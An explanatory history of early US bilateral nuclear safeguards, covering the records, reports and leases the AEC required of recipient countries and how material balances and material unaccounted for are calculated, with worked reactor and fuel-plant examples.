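# Material accounting reports and records audits in early US bilateral nuclear safeguards

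## Why the United States asked for accounts of the uranium it supplied

From 1955, the United States supplied reactors and enriched uranium to other countries for civil use. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency that owned the uranium, sent it abroad under bilateral "agreements for cooperation", in which the recipient promised not to use the material for weapons or any other military purpose. The recipient also promised to keep records, send reports and allow inspections by American officials. These controls are called safeguards. They are meant to detect diversion, which means taking declared material, or using a declared facility, for a purpose the agreement forbids.

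The United States still needs an agreement for cooperation with a country before it can export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). At first, American inspectors did the checking under these agreements. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told Congress in hearings published as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965) that bilateral safeguards had been an interim measure to let exports begin without undue delay. From 1963 the AEC handed the work over, country by country, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

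Under its early bilateral safeguards, the United States tried to keep track of the uranium it had supplied to about forty other countries by reading the accounts their governments kept and sending inspectors to check them. Officials had to ask how much a supplier can learn from accounts that the recipient keeps, a question people now ask about the chips that AI developers run.

### Uranium, plutonium and reactors

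Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in weight. Nearly all of it is uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235 (U-235), according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Glossary*. U-235 is the isotope that splits readily enough to sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. Very few governments in the 1950s owned an enrichment plant, so a country that wanted enriched fuel had to ask one of them for it.

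A supplier's concern should depend on the percentage of U-235 in the uranium. The US Energy Department contract terms that Argonne National Laboratory publishes define uranium with more than 20 percent U-235 as highly enriched and uranium with 20 percent or less as low-enriched. Highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb, while low-enriched uranium would first need much more enrichment. A country able to do that enrichment would have had little need to ask for fuel.

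For the same reason, the AEC kept its tallies in kilograms of U-235 rather than kilograms of uranium. The two amounts can differ greatly. In November 1958 the AEC leased France 55.2 kilograms of U-235 in about 3.7 tonnes of uranium, enriched to 1.5 percent and supplied as oxide powder for a reactor called Alizé. The same month it leased Denmark 4.5 kilograms of U-235 in about 5 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 90 percent, for a research reactor at Risø. The Danish consignment was much more dangerous than the French one. The figures come from a progress report for the year to June 1959, which the AEC and the State Department wrote for the National Security Council, the president's advisers on defence and foreign policy. Lay, the council's executive secretary, circulated the report in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

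Plutonium is the other bomb material, and any running reactor that contains uranium-238 makes it, whatever the reactor's purpose. When an atom of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 after a few days. Fuel that has been in a running reactor is called irradiated fuel, or spent fuel once it can no longer keep the reaction going efficiently. It is intensely radioactive, and nobody can use the plutonium in it until a chemical plant has dissolved the fuel and separated the plutonium out, which is called reprocessing. A reprocessing plant worries a supplier more than a reactor does, because the material inside is no longer in solid fuel elements that an inspector can count, but loose and easy to carry off. Plants that fabricate fuel for reactors have the same problem.

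The 1955 agreement between the United States and Argentina (United Nations Treaty Series, 1956) defines a research reactor roughly as one for producing neutrons and other radiation for experiments, medical therapy or training. The definition excludes power reactors and any reactor designed mainly to make bomb material. Research reactors are small. By mid-1959 the United States had helped to pay for 19 of them abroad, and most had a thermal power of 5 megawatts or less. A reactor that small makes little plutonium, so the supplier's main concern is the fuel that goes in, especially when it is highly enriched. AEC staff were somewhat reassured by how simple these reactors were. An inspector could often see and count the fuel elements, and removing a significant number would often stop the reactor from running.

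With a power reactor, which makes heat for electricity, the concern shifts to the plutonium in the used fuel. Seaborg gave Congress the example of the Yankee reactor in Massachusetts, which had a thermal power of 600 megawatts and could produce more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA's present planning figure is 8 kilograms for one bomb, so a single commercial plant could in principle produce enough plutonium for a dozen bombs a year.

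An operator can also misuse a reactor by secretly inserting uranium that the supplier did not ship and letting the neutrons turn some of it into plutonium. AEC staff called this the diversion of neutrons. It matters a great deal for anyone who relies on accounts, because none of the supplied fuel goes missing. According to *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001), a history that draws heavily on AEC and British government files, the earliest American agreements gave little or no control over plutonium that formed outside the supplied fuel elements, and officials noticed the gap only in 1956.

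### Atoms for Peace

Until 1954 American law kept nearly all nuclear technology in the country. The policy began to change on 8 December 1953, when President Eisenhower addressed the United Nations General Assembly. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would store it safely and allocate it for use in farming, medicine and, above all, generating electricity in places short of power. Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that the plan could start before anyone had agreed on a worldwide system of inspection.

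The agency took nearly four years to set up and did little as a bank for nuclear material. Ozga recounts that the Soviet Union hesitated, and in the autumn of 1954 the United States turned to agreements with individual countries. Willrich (1966) notes in *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had made such agreements possible. Turkey's agreement took effect first, on 10 June 1955, and more than twenty others followed before the end of the year. By the middle of 1959, the United States had 43 agreements in force, with 41 countries and the city of West Berlin, and had sent 286 kilograms of U-235 abroad. By the end of 1964, the AEC had distributed nuclear material worth about $117.5 million abroad, according to Willrich.

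The AEC leased or sold the uranium to the other government, which took custody of it and was responsible for it even where a university or a company ran the reactor. The fuel spent some years in the reactor, then cooled for a time in a pool of water. After that it usually went back to the United States for reprocessing.

Uranium that the AEC leased remained American property, and AEC officials saw some psychological advantage in that. Ozga found that they nevertheless came to prefer selling, because leasing cost the supplier more and safeguards applied either way. The United States had no owner's claim to the uranium it sold, so its right to ask what had become of that uranium rested on the agreement alone.

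### The agreements of 1955 and the agreements that followed

The agreements of 1955 covered little besides research reactors. Argentina's, which came into force on 29 July 1955, is typical. The AEC would lease Argentina fuel enriched to no more than 20 percent and containing up to 6 kilograms of U-235 at a time, with some extra to cover elements that were cooling or in transit. Argentina had to return used elements to the AEC with their form and contents unaltered, so it could not reprocess them itself unless the AEC agreed. Argentina would keep operating records and report every year, and AEC representatives could observe the fuel and the reactor "from time to time". When the agreement ended, Argentina had to return all the leased fuel to the United States at its own expense.

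In a February 1965 paper, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed with its hearings, AEC staff described these early agreements as containing, to a degree, their own safeguards. Six kilograms of U-235 at 20 percent enrichment comes to 30 kilograms of uranium, which nobody could make into a bomb without an enrichment plant, so even large errors in Argentina's accounts would have had little consequence. Ozga gives two reasons why the AEC chose low enrichment. A recipient was less likely to divert such fuel, and a reactor built for it could not run on uranium the country had mined itself, so the country could not use the reactor to make plutonium secretly from domestic supplies.

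Power reactors needed a different kind of agreement because they would leave large amounts of plutonium in other countries' hands. From 1956 the United States therefore negotiated what the AEC called comprehensive agreements. These gave American inspectors access at all times to all places and data, as far as they needed it to account for the material and check that its use was peaceful. The United States could also review a facility's design to make sure that safeguards would work there, require satisfactory records, and approve the arrangements for reprocessing. If supplied uranium produced plutonium that then fuelled another reactor, the material produced in that second reactor also fell under safeguards. The recipient could keep its plutonium as long as it used it peacefully and under safeguards.

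On paper, these were remarkable powers for one state to hold inside another. AEC staff acknowledged that the powers had come before the methods for using them. The detailed techniques could wait because reactors that made plutonium in quantity were still several years away. Even by 1965, American inspectors had looked mostly at research reactors and the plants that made fuel for them.

In 1958 the AEC relaxed the 20 percent limit and began to allow exports of uranium enriched up to 90 percent for certain reactors, provided the recipient's agreement contained comprehensive safeguards. Its official reasoning was that the limit duplicated protection the agreements already gave, and that keeping it might suggest a lack of faith in safeguards. Ozga shows that commerce also played a large part, since the British set no such limit and American officials expected to lose customers to them. The Danish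 fuel of November 1958 was among the early results. The change made accurate accounts much more important, because a supplier could tolerate some vagueness about the location of uranium too weak for a bomb, but a discrepancy of even a few kilograms was serious at 90 percent enrichment.

### Detecting diversion and testing the records

The AEC paper of 1965 says that safeguards "detect, rather than prevent, diversion". Any preventive effect is indirect and comes from a government's fear of the consequences of being caught. Where the chance of detection is high, the paper says, prevention is probably close to total.

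The chance of getting caught does not seem enough to deter diversion without a serious consequence, and the consequences in the bilateral agreements were mild. Ozga notes that suppliers regarded enforcement as moot because the recipients were friendly nations, and that if an agreement broke down, the recipient had only to return the materials. That might worry a country that depended on American fuel for its power stations, but it would worry a country less if it had already obtained the plutonium it wanted. The AEC conceded that how well safeguards prevent diversion is ultimately a political question. How well they detect it is at least partly a technical question, and depends in part on the quality of the accounts.

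AEC staff described the system as having two elements. The first was keeping and reviewing records that show all nuclear material received, produced, consumed and transferred, and where it is now. The second was on-site inspection to check whether the records were true. Inspectors could take an inventory, counting and measuring what was there and comparing it with the reported figures. Or they could rely on physical security, for instance by sealing a reactor so that nobody could open it unnoticed, as the IAEA did at Yankee. In the typical American bilateral inspection, as the AEC described it in July 1965, inspectors compared objects and measurements with the records and used no physical security measures.

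AEC staff rated record-keeping as a means of control in its own right when uranium crossed a border, because two governments recorded the same transfer and each set of books could be checked against the other. They rated it much lower for material that stayed inside one country, because a government intent on diversion could falsify its own books. Inspectors would then use the records mainly to decide where to look.

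The AEC had its own figures for the uranium it shipped, and it could analyse the spent fuel that came back for reprocessing. The recipient's accounts had to cover the time between. For a small research reactor, those accounts covered dozens of fuel elements in a pool or tank. A power reactor was harder to account for, because its spent fuel contained plutonium that had not existed when the AEC weighed the shipment, and the first estimate of the amount had to come from the operator's records.

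## The records and reports recipients had to keep

The United States could require four kinds of document from a recipient, but an agreement that required one did not necessarily require the others.

An operating record is a facility's log of how it ran. At a reactor, the important entries are the power level and the burnup, which is how much energy a fuel element has yielded. An engineer can use the burnup to estimate how much U-235 the element has used up and how much plutonium has formed inside it. A transfer record accompanies a shipment and gives the sender, receiver, date, amount of uranium and enrichment. An inventory listing shows what is in a place on a particular day, ideally with the serial number and position of every fuel element. A material balance report states how much material a facility received, produced, consumed, lost and shipped out over a period, and how much it still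 held at the end. The shipment figures come from the transfer records, the consumption from the operating record and the closing stock from an inventory listing.

A research reactor might receive thirty fuel elements in January, twenty for the core and ten spares, and lose a spare to theft in March. The operating record would look normal all year because a spare does not affect how the reactor runs. The transfer record would still correctly show that thirty elements arrived. A December inventory would list twenty-nine, but a reader who had only that list would have no reason to think the number was wrong. Comparing the two numbers would reveal the theft, and nobody can write an honest material balance report without making that comparison.

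### One sentence in the agreement of 1955

One sentence in Article VI of Argentina's first agreement, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, required the country to keep records of its research reactors' power levels and fuel burnup and to report on both to the AEC every year. The next sentence gave the AEC the right to observe the fuel and the reactor on request. The rest of the article committed Argentina, in general terms, to maintain whatever safeguards were necessary to keep the uranium safe and confine it to the agreed purpose, and included a similar promise about reactor equipment bought in the United States.

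The only document Argentina had to give the AEC was an annual summary of its operating records. It did not have to list its fuel elements or their locations, report losses, estimate the plutonium in used fuel, or draw up a material balance. The Americans could look at the fuel and the reactor, but they had no explicit right to read the logbooks behind the annual report or take their own measurements. Under a literal reading of Article VI, an Argentine official could have complied by sending a one-page letter with a few figures for each reactor.

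The AEC could do some of the material accounting without reports from Argentina. It knew how much uranium it had shipped and how much had come back, so it could check from Washington that Argentina never held more than its 6 kilograms of U-235 and the permitted extra. It could not tell from Washington how hard the reactor had run, and Argentina had to report this. An AEC representative who counted the elements during a visit could also compare the total with the AEC's shipping papers to get a rough balance without Argentina's help.

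The weakness was that, without a visit, the AEC might not learn that an element was missing until Argentina had to return the fuel. The agreement ran until July 1960 and could be renewed. That delay was probably tolerable for uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent.

The recipient government submitted the reports and was responsible for the fuel, even if someone else ran the reactor. The AEC therefore dealt with one correspondent per country, and either the reactor staff or the ministry could make errors in the figures or falsify them.

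### Certificates and receipts

Transfer records for leased fuel were governed by the lease, which the recipient signed in addition to an agreement for cooperation. The lease set out who would measure the uranium and who would sign for it. Japan's first lease, dated 23 November 1956, covered about 10 kilograms of uranium containing 2 kilograms of U-235, for a "solution-type" research reactor at Tokai-mura ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement of Lease of Special Nuclear Material*, 1956). The fuel in such a reactor is a uranium salt dissolved in water, so there are no fuel elements to count and the accounts depend on chemical analysis.

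An American contractor working for Japan would prepare the fuel. Japan and the AEC would agree on when in the process to take samples, jointly choose an analyst and split the cost, and the analyst's result would settle the enrichment. The contractor would certify the quantity to both governments, and Japan would give a receipt at the point of export. When the fuel returned to the United States, a jointly chosen analyst would measure it. Japan would then pay the difference in value between the uranium exported and the uranium returned, in addition to a yearly charge of 4 percent of the uranium's initial value.

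The second lease, of 8 May 1957, was for a heavy-water reactor with solid fuel at the same site. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Agreement of Lease of Special Nuclear Material* (1957) required the contractor to identify each fuel element and certify how much enriched uranium it contained. Both sides would accept the enrichment the AEC had stated when it supplied the uranium, unless Japan requested and paid for a separate analysis. If an element was lost or stolen, Japan had to pay the AEC the full initial value of the uranium within thirty days of the two sides agreeing that it was gone. The AEC would also consult the operating records for a commercial purpose, to judge whether the uranium and plutonium left in a used element were worth the cost of reprocessing.

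Under both leases, the AEC got a careful measurement at the start and another at the end, but Japan did not have to report its stock in between. This suited the AEC as owner, since it would receive either the uranium or its price, but was less satisfactory for safeguards. If the solution came back with less U-235 than expected, Japan paid the same amount whether the reactor had burned the uranium, a technician had spilled it or somebody had taken it.

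### What the comprehensive agreement of 1962 added

Argentina signed a new agreement on 22 June 1962, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed it with the record of a hearing held three days later. Argentina could now obtain fuel for power reactors, up to a net total of 65 kilograms of U-235. The AEC could also choose to supply uranium enriched up to 90 percent for reactors that needed no more than 8 kilograms of U-235 in a fuel load. Article IX replaced Article VI of the 1955 agreement.

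| Subject | 1955 agreement | 1962 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Power levels and fuel burnup | Operating records, which the AEC could require Argentina to keep and to produce |
| Reports | Every year, on power levels and burnup | Whenever the AEC requested them, to help account for material |
| Material covered | Leased uranium | Supplied material, and anything recovered from it or produced by using supplied material or equipment |
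| Access | Observation of the fuel and the reactor from time to time | All places and data necessary to account for the material |
| Measurements | No provision | Independent measurements by American personnel |
| Design | No provision | AEC review of reactors and other relevant equipment |
| Idle material | No provision | Storage in a facility of the AEC's choice, on demand |
| Breach | No specific remedy | Suspension or termination of the agreement, and return of material and equipment |

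The word "data" in the access clause probably mattered most to an auditor. In 1955 the AEC had a right to receive a report, and in 1962 it gained the right to visit the reactor, examine the records used to compile the report, and measure the fuel if those records looked doubtful. The AEC had to consult Argentina before naming inspectors, and Argentina could insist on sending its own people with them.

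Under the 1955 text, Argentina reported burnup, from which the AEC could estimate the plutonium produced in the fuel, but nobody had to enter that plutonium in an account. From 1962, Argentina had to account for the plutonium itself, including any formed from its own uranium in a US-supplied reactor.

The later agreement was looser in one respect. It dropped the annual report and set no other reporting interval. It also did not list what a report had to contain, and the phrase "material balance" appears nowhere in Article IX. The United States had a right to "request and receive reports", so Argentina did not have to report by any particular date unless the AEC asked it to. How much a recipient had to write down, and how often, now depended on AEC staff. They did use the right, and by 1965 countries under bilateral safeguards were sending periodic material balance reports, which inspectors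 read before each visit.

Checking the 65-kilogram ceiling required no report from Argentina, because both governments could calculate the net amount from transfer records. The agreement defines the net amount as all the U-235 sold or leased to Argentina, minus whatever Argentina had returned or had transferred to another country with American approval. U-235 burned in a reactor still counted, so the net amount would normally be higher than the amount in the country.

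The older type of agreement also lasted well into the 1960s. In May 1962 the United States extended Brazil's 1955 agreement to August 1964 and left its safeguards clause unchanged. That clause was paragraph C of Article VI, as in Argentina's old agreement. The same amendment allowed Brazil up to 250 grams of plutonium as foils and sources for research. If the Brazilian clause read like the Argentine one, an annual report on reactor power and burnup would not have covered that plutonium, since it was not meant for reactor fuel.

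### The forms the AEC prescribed

The AEC used its contracts to settle some of what the agreements left open. The *Special Nuclear Material Lease Agreement* of 19 May 1961 ("The World and Japan" Database, 1961) required Japan to submit transfer documents for receipts and shipments, reports of loss or consumption, and inventory reports, all "as the Commission may prescribe". Japan also had to keep adequate records of the receipt, possession, transfer and use of the material, and to show them to the AEC on reasonable notice.

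The AEC used these papers to keep an account for Japan. It debited the value of each delivery, credited each return, and calculated the charge for using the uranium from the daily balance. It notified Japan of every entry, and Japan had to point out mistakes promptly. The AEC normally billed Japan twice a year for use, loss and consumption, which suggests that Japan reported its losses and consumption at least that often, although the lease sets no interval.

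The AEC transfer form had legal force. It recorded the shipper's quantities, which became final unless the receiver objected in writing and supplied supporting measurements within sixty days. If the two sides could not settle a disagreement over quantity, an umpire acceptable to both would repeat the measurement or analyse an official sample. The side whose figure was further from the umpire's would pay the fee, which gave both sides a reason to measure carefully.

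Under the sixty-day rule, a recipient without a good laboratory could let the deadline pass and copy the AEC's figure into its own ledger. The two governments' ledgers would then agree even though only the AEC had measured the uranium, so comparing them would not independently check the measurement.

By 1970 the AEC wanted much more. The *Lease Agreement for Special Nuclear Material* of 25 September 1970 ("The World and Japan" Database) required Japan to keep records of the material's location and movement as well as its receipt and use. Japan's reports had to give the quantities received, physically present, consumed and transferred, so they were in effect material balance reports. Japan also had to take a physical inventory at least once every twelve months and ensure that anyone else holding the material did the same. The AEC could check the reports through audits and sampling, but it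 needed Japan's consent to cut open a finished fuel element.

The 1970 lease also defines "consumed" material to include "material unaccounted for", which is the amount by which the books exceed what a physical inventory finds. The 1961 lease's definition does not mention it. Under the 1970 lease, Japan would thus pay for uranium that nobody could find as though a reactor had burned it. This is sensible for billing, since somebody has to bear the loss, but a safeguards official would want the two amounts listed separately because the missing uranium still needs an explanation.

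The leases do not reproduce the AEC's report forms or its instructions to foreign governments, and no public copy of either seems to be available. A domestic form, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear Material Draft* (1960), gives some idea of the style. The AEC filled it in for an engineering school in New Jersey. It resembles a bank draft, instructing a supplying office to deliver material to a named representative on or about a certain date, with spaces for a description and a weight in kilograms. The material here was metal slugs in aluminium jackets. The form records one delivery inside the United States, so it does not show what a foreign government had to report about its stock.

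### Canada's form for a detailed report

The fullest surviving description of a report on supplied uranium comes from Canada, which exported natural uranium. In 1958 Canada was discussing safeguards with the United States and Britain, and each of the three had agreed to write a paper with its views. Canada's paper, *The Application of Safeguards to Nuclear Exports* (1958), was a secret document that Canadian officials gave to the State Department and then, on 24 September, to the American delegate at the IAEA conference in Vienna. It was a proposal and did not bind the AEC or the countries that received American fuel. But Canada attached its standard safeguards article, whose rights to records, reports and access are very close to those the United States obtained from Argentina in 1962. The American right to request reports would easily have covered the kind of report Canada described.

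The Canadians would let a country keep its accounts by any method that showed the quantity and location of all stocks and supplied the answers to a set of questions. The country would have to give every fuel element made from Canadian uranium its own serial number and record the element's location until it was dissolved. It would report every two to six months, depending on what control required. Canada, or an outside body of its choosing, would check each report and then formally accept it. The Canadians thought a government might like to publicise the acceptance as evidence that its programme was peaceful.

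The questions fall into five categories, which follow the uranium from delivery to separated plutonium. For example, a country might buy uranium in bulk and make some of it into fuel element number 214. In the first category, which covers uranium that has not yet been in a reactor, the country would report a smaller bulk stock and list element 214 among the elements produced domestically. When the operator loads the element, it moves to the second category, which has a separate report for each reactor. There the operator gives the element's position in the core, the power it has generated since the last report and its calculated plutonium content. When the operator removes the element, the operator enters its serial number again, with the power it generated while in the reactor and the plutonium it should now contain.

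The third category has a report for each storage area. For element 214, the report gives the amount of plutonium and where the element came from, and when the element leaves, the operator has to explain what happened to it. The fourth category covers chemical processing, with a report for each plant. Processing dissolves the element, so its serial number is no longer used. Instead, the plant reports the plutonium and depleted uranium it has separated, where they are, and an estimate of how much of each it has lost. The fifth category covers the separated plutonium. The country states the plutonium's chemical compound, isotopic composition and location, and explains every disbursement and loss.

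Most movements should therefore appear twice, once as a removal and once as an arrival. If the reactor report shows that element 214 came out in April and no storage report shows it going in, a clerk in Ottawa can spot the discrepancy without visiting the site. An annual statement of power and burnup, like the one Argentina had to send the AEC, does not allow this check.

Only the fifth category sets out a full material balance, with an opening quantity, receipts, disbursements and losses, and a closing quantity. In the other four, the reader has to take the opening stock from the previous report, so a missing or late report would leave the reader without that figure. The entries also rest on evidence of differing quality. An inspector can read a serial number off an element, but the plutonium content of an element in a reactor or a storage pond can only be calculated from the operator's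 own power figures until the processing plant measures what is in the solution. The Canadians asked for both figures, so they could compare the reactor operator's calculation with the plant's measurement.

The entry for estimated losses is harder to check because it is the operator's own estimate. Every processing plant loses some plutonium in its waste and equipment, so a report of no losses would be hard to believe. An operator who had taken a small amount of plutonium could include it in the estimated losses without contradicting any other entry on the form.

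## How a material balance is drawn up and closed

To close a material balance, an accountant puts the figures from a material balance report into one sum. The result is the material unaccounted for (MUF), the gap between the books and the physical inventory:

MUF = beginning inventory + receipts + production − shipments − consumption − measured losses − ending physical inventory

The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the IAEA's compact version of the material balance equation as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE. PB and PE are the physical inventories at the beginning and end of the period, X is the sum of the increases in between, and Y is the sum of the decreases. The terms in parentheses add up to the book inventory. A positive MUF means the staff found less material than the books showed, and a negative MUF means they found more.

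A material balance covers a defined area, which accountants call a material balance area. It can be a whole plant or one storeroom. Each material also needs its own account, because a reactor consumes U-235 and produces plutonium.

| Term | Who supplies the figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | The facility | The closing figure of its previous report |
| Receipts | The shipper, and the receiver if it can | Measurement |
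| Production | The reactor operator | Calculation from the reactor's power |
| Shipments | The facility | Measurement, or calculation for spent fuel |
| Consumption | The reactor operator | Calculation from the reactor's power |
| Measured losses | The plant operator | Measurement, or an estimate based on one |
| Ending physical inventory | The facility | A count, or weighing and chemical analysis |

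American facilities still report in much the same way. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Instructions for the Preparation and Distribution of Material Status Reports*, a reactor operator enters calculated quantities for the plutonium produced and the uranium lost through fission. The MUF, now called the inventory difference, has its own line among the removals, so the totals on the two sides of the form must agree. A report can therefore balance even when a large amount of uranium is missing, and the missing amount appears only on that line.

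### Items and bulk material

Taking the ending physical inventory may involve very different work in different places. The National Research Council's *Material Control and Accounting in the Department of Energy's Nuclear Fuel Complex* (1989) distinguishes between identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies and sealed containers of measured material, and material in bulk form. Staff can inventory items by counting them, reading their serial numbers and checking their seals. Each item keeps the value it was given when its material could last be measured.

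When material is counted as items, the MUF should be zero, and any other result points to a clerical mistake or a missing item. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells reactor operators not to report an inventory difference, because each item should have the same value in the book inventory and the physical inventory. A reactor's physical inventory therefore confirms that the fuel elements are there but provides no new information about how much uranium they contain.

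David Sinden lectured on Canadian power reactors at the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *International Training Course on Nuclear Materials Accountability for Safeguards Purposes* (1980). He argued that if every irradiated fuel bundle is in the storage pool, it hardly matters whether the plutonium estimate is wrong by one percent or by tens of percent, at least until someone dissolves the fuel. That seems right as long as the bundles are genuine and the inspectors know about all of them. Sinden wanted cameras, seals and bundle counters to make sure of it.

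Staff cannot tell how much uranium is in bulk material, such as powder, solution or scrap, by counting the cans. They calculate the amount of U-235 by multiplying three measurements: the net weight of the material, the fraction of that weight that is uranium, and the fraction of the uranium that is U-235. For example, 10 kilograms of oxide powder that is 88 percent uranium, enriched to 90 percent, contains 7.92 kilograms of U-235.

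A chemist can find the uranium fraction by heating a sample until it becomes an oxide of known composition and weighing the oxide, or by dissolving the sample and measuring how much of a reagent it uses up. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, measures the enrichment. But Carleton Bingham, who ran the US government's nuclear measurement laboratory, warned in the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory course that an unrepresentative sample can invalidate even the best analysis. A drum of used filters, rags and floor sweepings is harder to sample representatively than a well-mixed powder.

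### An illustrative balance for a research reactor

Suppose a new research reactor receives twenty fuel elements, each containing 200 grams of U-235, for a total of 4.00 kilograms. It has no earlier stock and ships nothing out. During the year it runs at a thermal power of 1 megawatt for the equivalent of 200 full days, producing 200 megawatt-days of heat.

Fred Tingey, a statistician who lectured on research reactors in the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory course, showed how to turn that heat into a loss of uranium. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, from which it follows that 1.05 grams of U-235 split for every megawatt-day. Some U-235 atoms absorb a neutron without splitting and become uranium-236, which is no use as fuel. If *a* is the number of atoms that do this for each one that splits, then:

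U-235 consumed, in grams = 1.05 × (1 + *a*) × megawatt-days

Tingey gave values of *a* from 0.175 to 0.235, depending on the reactor and its fuel, which means that a megawatt-day consumes between 1.23 and 1.30 grams. At 1.25 grams, the reactor in the example consumes 250 grams of U-235. About 210 grams split and 40 grams turn into uranium-236. The balance, in kilograms of U-235, is:

| Entry | Amount |
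|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | 0.00 |
| Receipts | + 4.00 |
| Consumption | − 0.25 |
| Book inventory | 3.75 |

At the end of the year, the staff count twenty elements and add up the values on their cards to get 3.75 kilograms. The MUF is zero, although nobody has measured the material. The elements are too radioactive to handle, and weighing them would not show how much material had been used up, since the fragments of the split atoms are still inside. The count would immediately reveal a missing element, but not an error in the power readings. If those readings were 10 percent too low, the true stock would be about 25 grams below the book value.

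In a reactor with forced cooling, the operator calculates the power from the flow of water and its rise in temperature. A flow of 30 litres a second that leaves the core 8°C warmer carries away about 1 megawatt. Tingey found the temperature easy to check, but warned that a badly calibrated flowmeter could cause a serious error, because it would be wrong in the same direction every day. This method may not work for a reactor at the bottom of an open pool. One alternative is to run the reactor at a steady power, let the pool warm up, and calculate the heat from the temperature rise and the volume of water.

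The operator also has to divide the 250 grams among the twenty elements, because they may leave the reactor at different times. Elements near the middle of the core are usually exposed to more neutrons and burn faster. To measure the difference, the staff can put a cobalt wire in each element, expose the core briefly, and measure how radioactive each wire has become. They then weight each element's share of the loss by its neutron exposure and its U-235 content. In the example, the average element loses 12.5 grams. One with 1.4 times the average exposure would lose 17.5 grams, and its card would show 182.5 grams left. Tingey knew of no way to check these individual figures except by dissolving the elements one by one.

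### An illustrative balance for a fuel plant

A plant that makes fuel elements has a harder inventory to take, because uranium arrives there as a chemical compound and passes through furnaces, presses and machine tools. Suppose that such a plant has the following year, again in kilograms of U-235:

| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | 40.0 |
| Receipts | + 100.0 |
| Shipments | − 110.0 |
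| Measured losses | − 0.5 |
| Book inventory | 29.5 |
| Ending physical inventory | − 29.0 |
| MUF | 0.5 |

The plant has no reactor, so it neither produces nor consumes nuclear material. Half a kilogram is missing from the stock, and whether that is alarming depends on how well the plant can measure the other quantities.

The missing uranium may still be in the building. Powder settles in ventilation ducts, and solution stays in pipes and tanks. This material is called holdup. To find it, the plant has to stop production and clean out the equipment, and the National Research Council notes that the cleaning may be incomplete and that the residue is often too uneven to measure well. If 0.3 kilograms of the missing uranium were in a duct and the staff recovered it the following year, the next balance would show a gain, recorded as a MUF of −0.3 kilograms, because it would open with the 29.0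 kilograms actually found, provided everything else matched.

Some uranium leaves the plant as waste in rinse water, exhaust air and discarded filters. These process losses belong in the balance as measured losses if the plant has measured them, and otherwise become part of the MUF. How much is recorded as measured loss and how much as MUF is partly a matter of judgement. If the plant had estimated its discards at 1.0 kilogram instead of 0.5, the MUF would have been zero with the same uranium in inventory.

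The receipts may be wrong too. The supplier of the 100.0 kilograms may have certified 100.2, because the supplier and the plant took different samples and used different instruments. The 0.2 kilograms is a shipper-receiver difference. If the plant enters its own measurement, the difference remains a disagreement about one shipment, which the two sides can settle while they still have samples. If the plant enters the supplier's figure, the book inventory rises to 29.7 kilograms and the MUF to 0.7. The sixty-day rule in the AEC's leases to Japan made a recipient with a weak laboratory likely to enter the supplier's figure.

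The missing half kilogram could also be in the 110.0 kilograms of finished fuel, if the elements contain slightly more uranium than the plant recorded. Or somebody could have stolen it. The equation gives the same result in every case, so an accountant can conclude from it only that the discrepancy arose inside the boundary, or in the measurements made there, between one physical inventory and the next.

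More frequent inventories would narrow down when a discrepancy arose, and smaller balance areas would narrow down where, but both cost money. Donald Cobb noted in the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory course that a plant can shut down for inventory only so often and still be productive. By 1980, American plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium typically had to take inventory every two or six months, according to Robert Keepin, who led the laboratory's safeguards research. The count had to include scrap and waste, although they were hard to measure.

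### Closing the reactor's balance at the reprocessing plant

The research reactor's 3.75 kilograms remains a calculated figure until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and measures its U-235 for the first time since it entered the reactor. The spent fuel is also shipped using the calculated figure. Tingey described shipments to the reprocessing plant as based on burnup calculations, with no attempt to assay the elements directly. The plant dissolves a batch of elements in acid, measures the volume or weight of the solution and analyses a sample for uranium and its isotopes.

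AEC staff considered this analysis the final check on whether anyone had diverted research reactor fuel. It can also test the reactor operator's logbook, because the uranium-236 in the solution is a record of how much U-235 the reactor consumed. Let *r* be the weight of uranium-236 divided by the weight of U-235, with r₀ for the fresh fuel and r₁ for the dissolved fuel. Tingey's relationship then comes to:

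Fraction of the original U-235 consumed = (r₁ − r₀) ÷ (*a*/(1 + *a*) + r₁)

Suppose in the same example that the fresh fuel contained no uranium-236 and that the reprocessing plant finds only 3.65 kilograms of U-235, 0.10 kilograms less than the book value. If the solution contains about 1.53 grams of uranium-236 for every 100 grams of U-235, the formula gives a consumption of 0.35 kilograms. Subtracting that from the original 4.00 kilograms leaves 3.65, so no fuel is missing, but the reactor has produced about 40 percent more heat than its operator reported, which an inspector would want explained. If the solution contains only 1.07 grams per 100, the reactor consumed 0.25 kilograms, as the operator said, and the missing 0.10 kilograms needs another explanation. The result depends on *a*, but the two cases remain distinguishable for any value in Tingey's range.

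The check is less precise when the plant dissolves only part of a core. The plant then has to compare its result with the operator's figures for those fuel elements, which depend on how the operator divided the burnup among them. Tingey expected this to be the main uncertainty unless the plant had accumulated a great deal of data.

Much of this measurement's value to the AEC depended on where it took place. When a foreign research reactor's fuel returned to the United States, the AEC could get a result that did not rely on the recipient's flowmeter or cards. If a country had its fuel reprocessed elsewhere, the AEC had to rely on the foreign plant's analysis or on inspectors who could take their own samples there.

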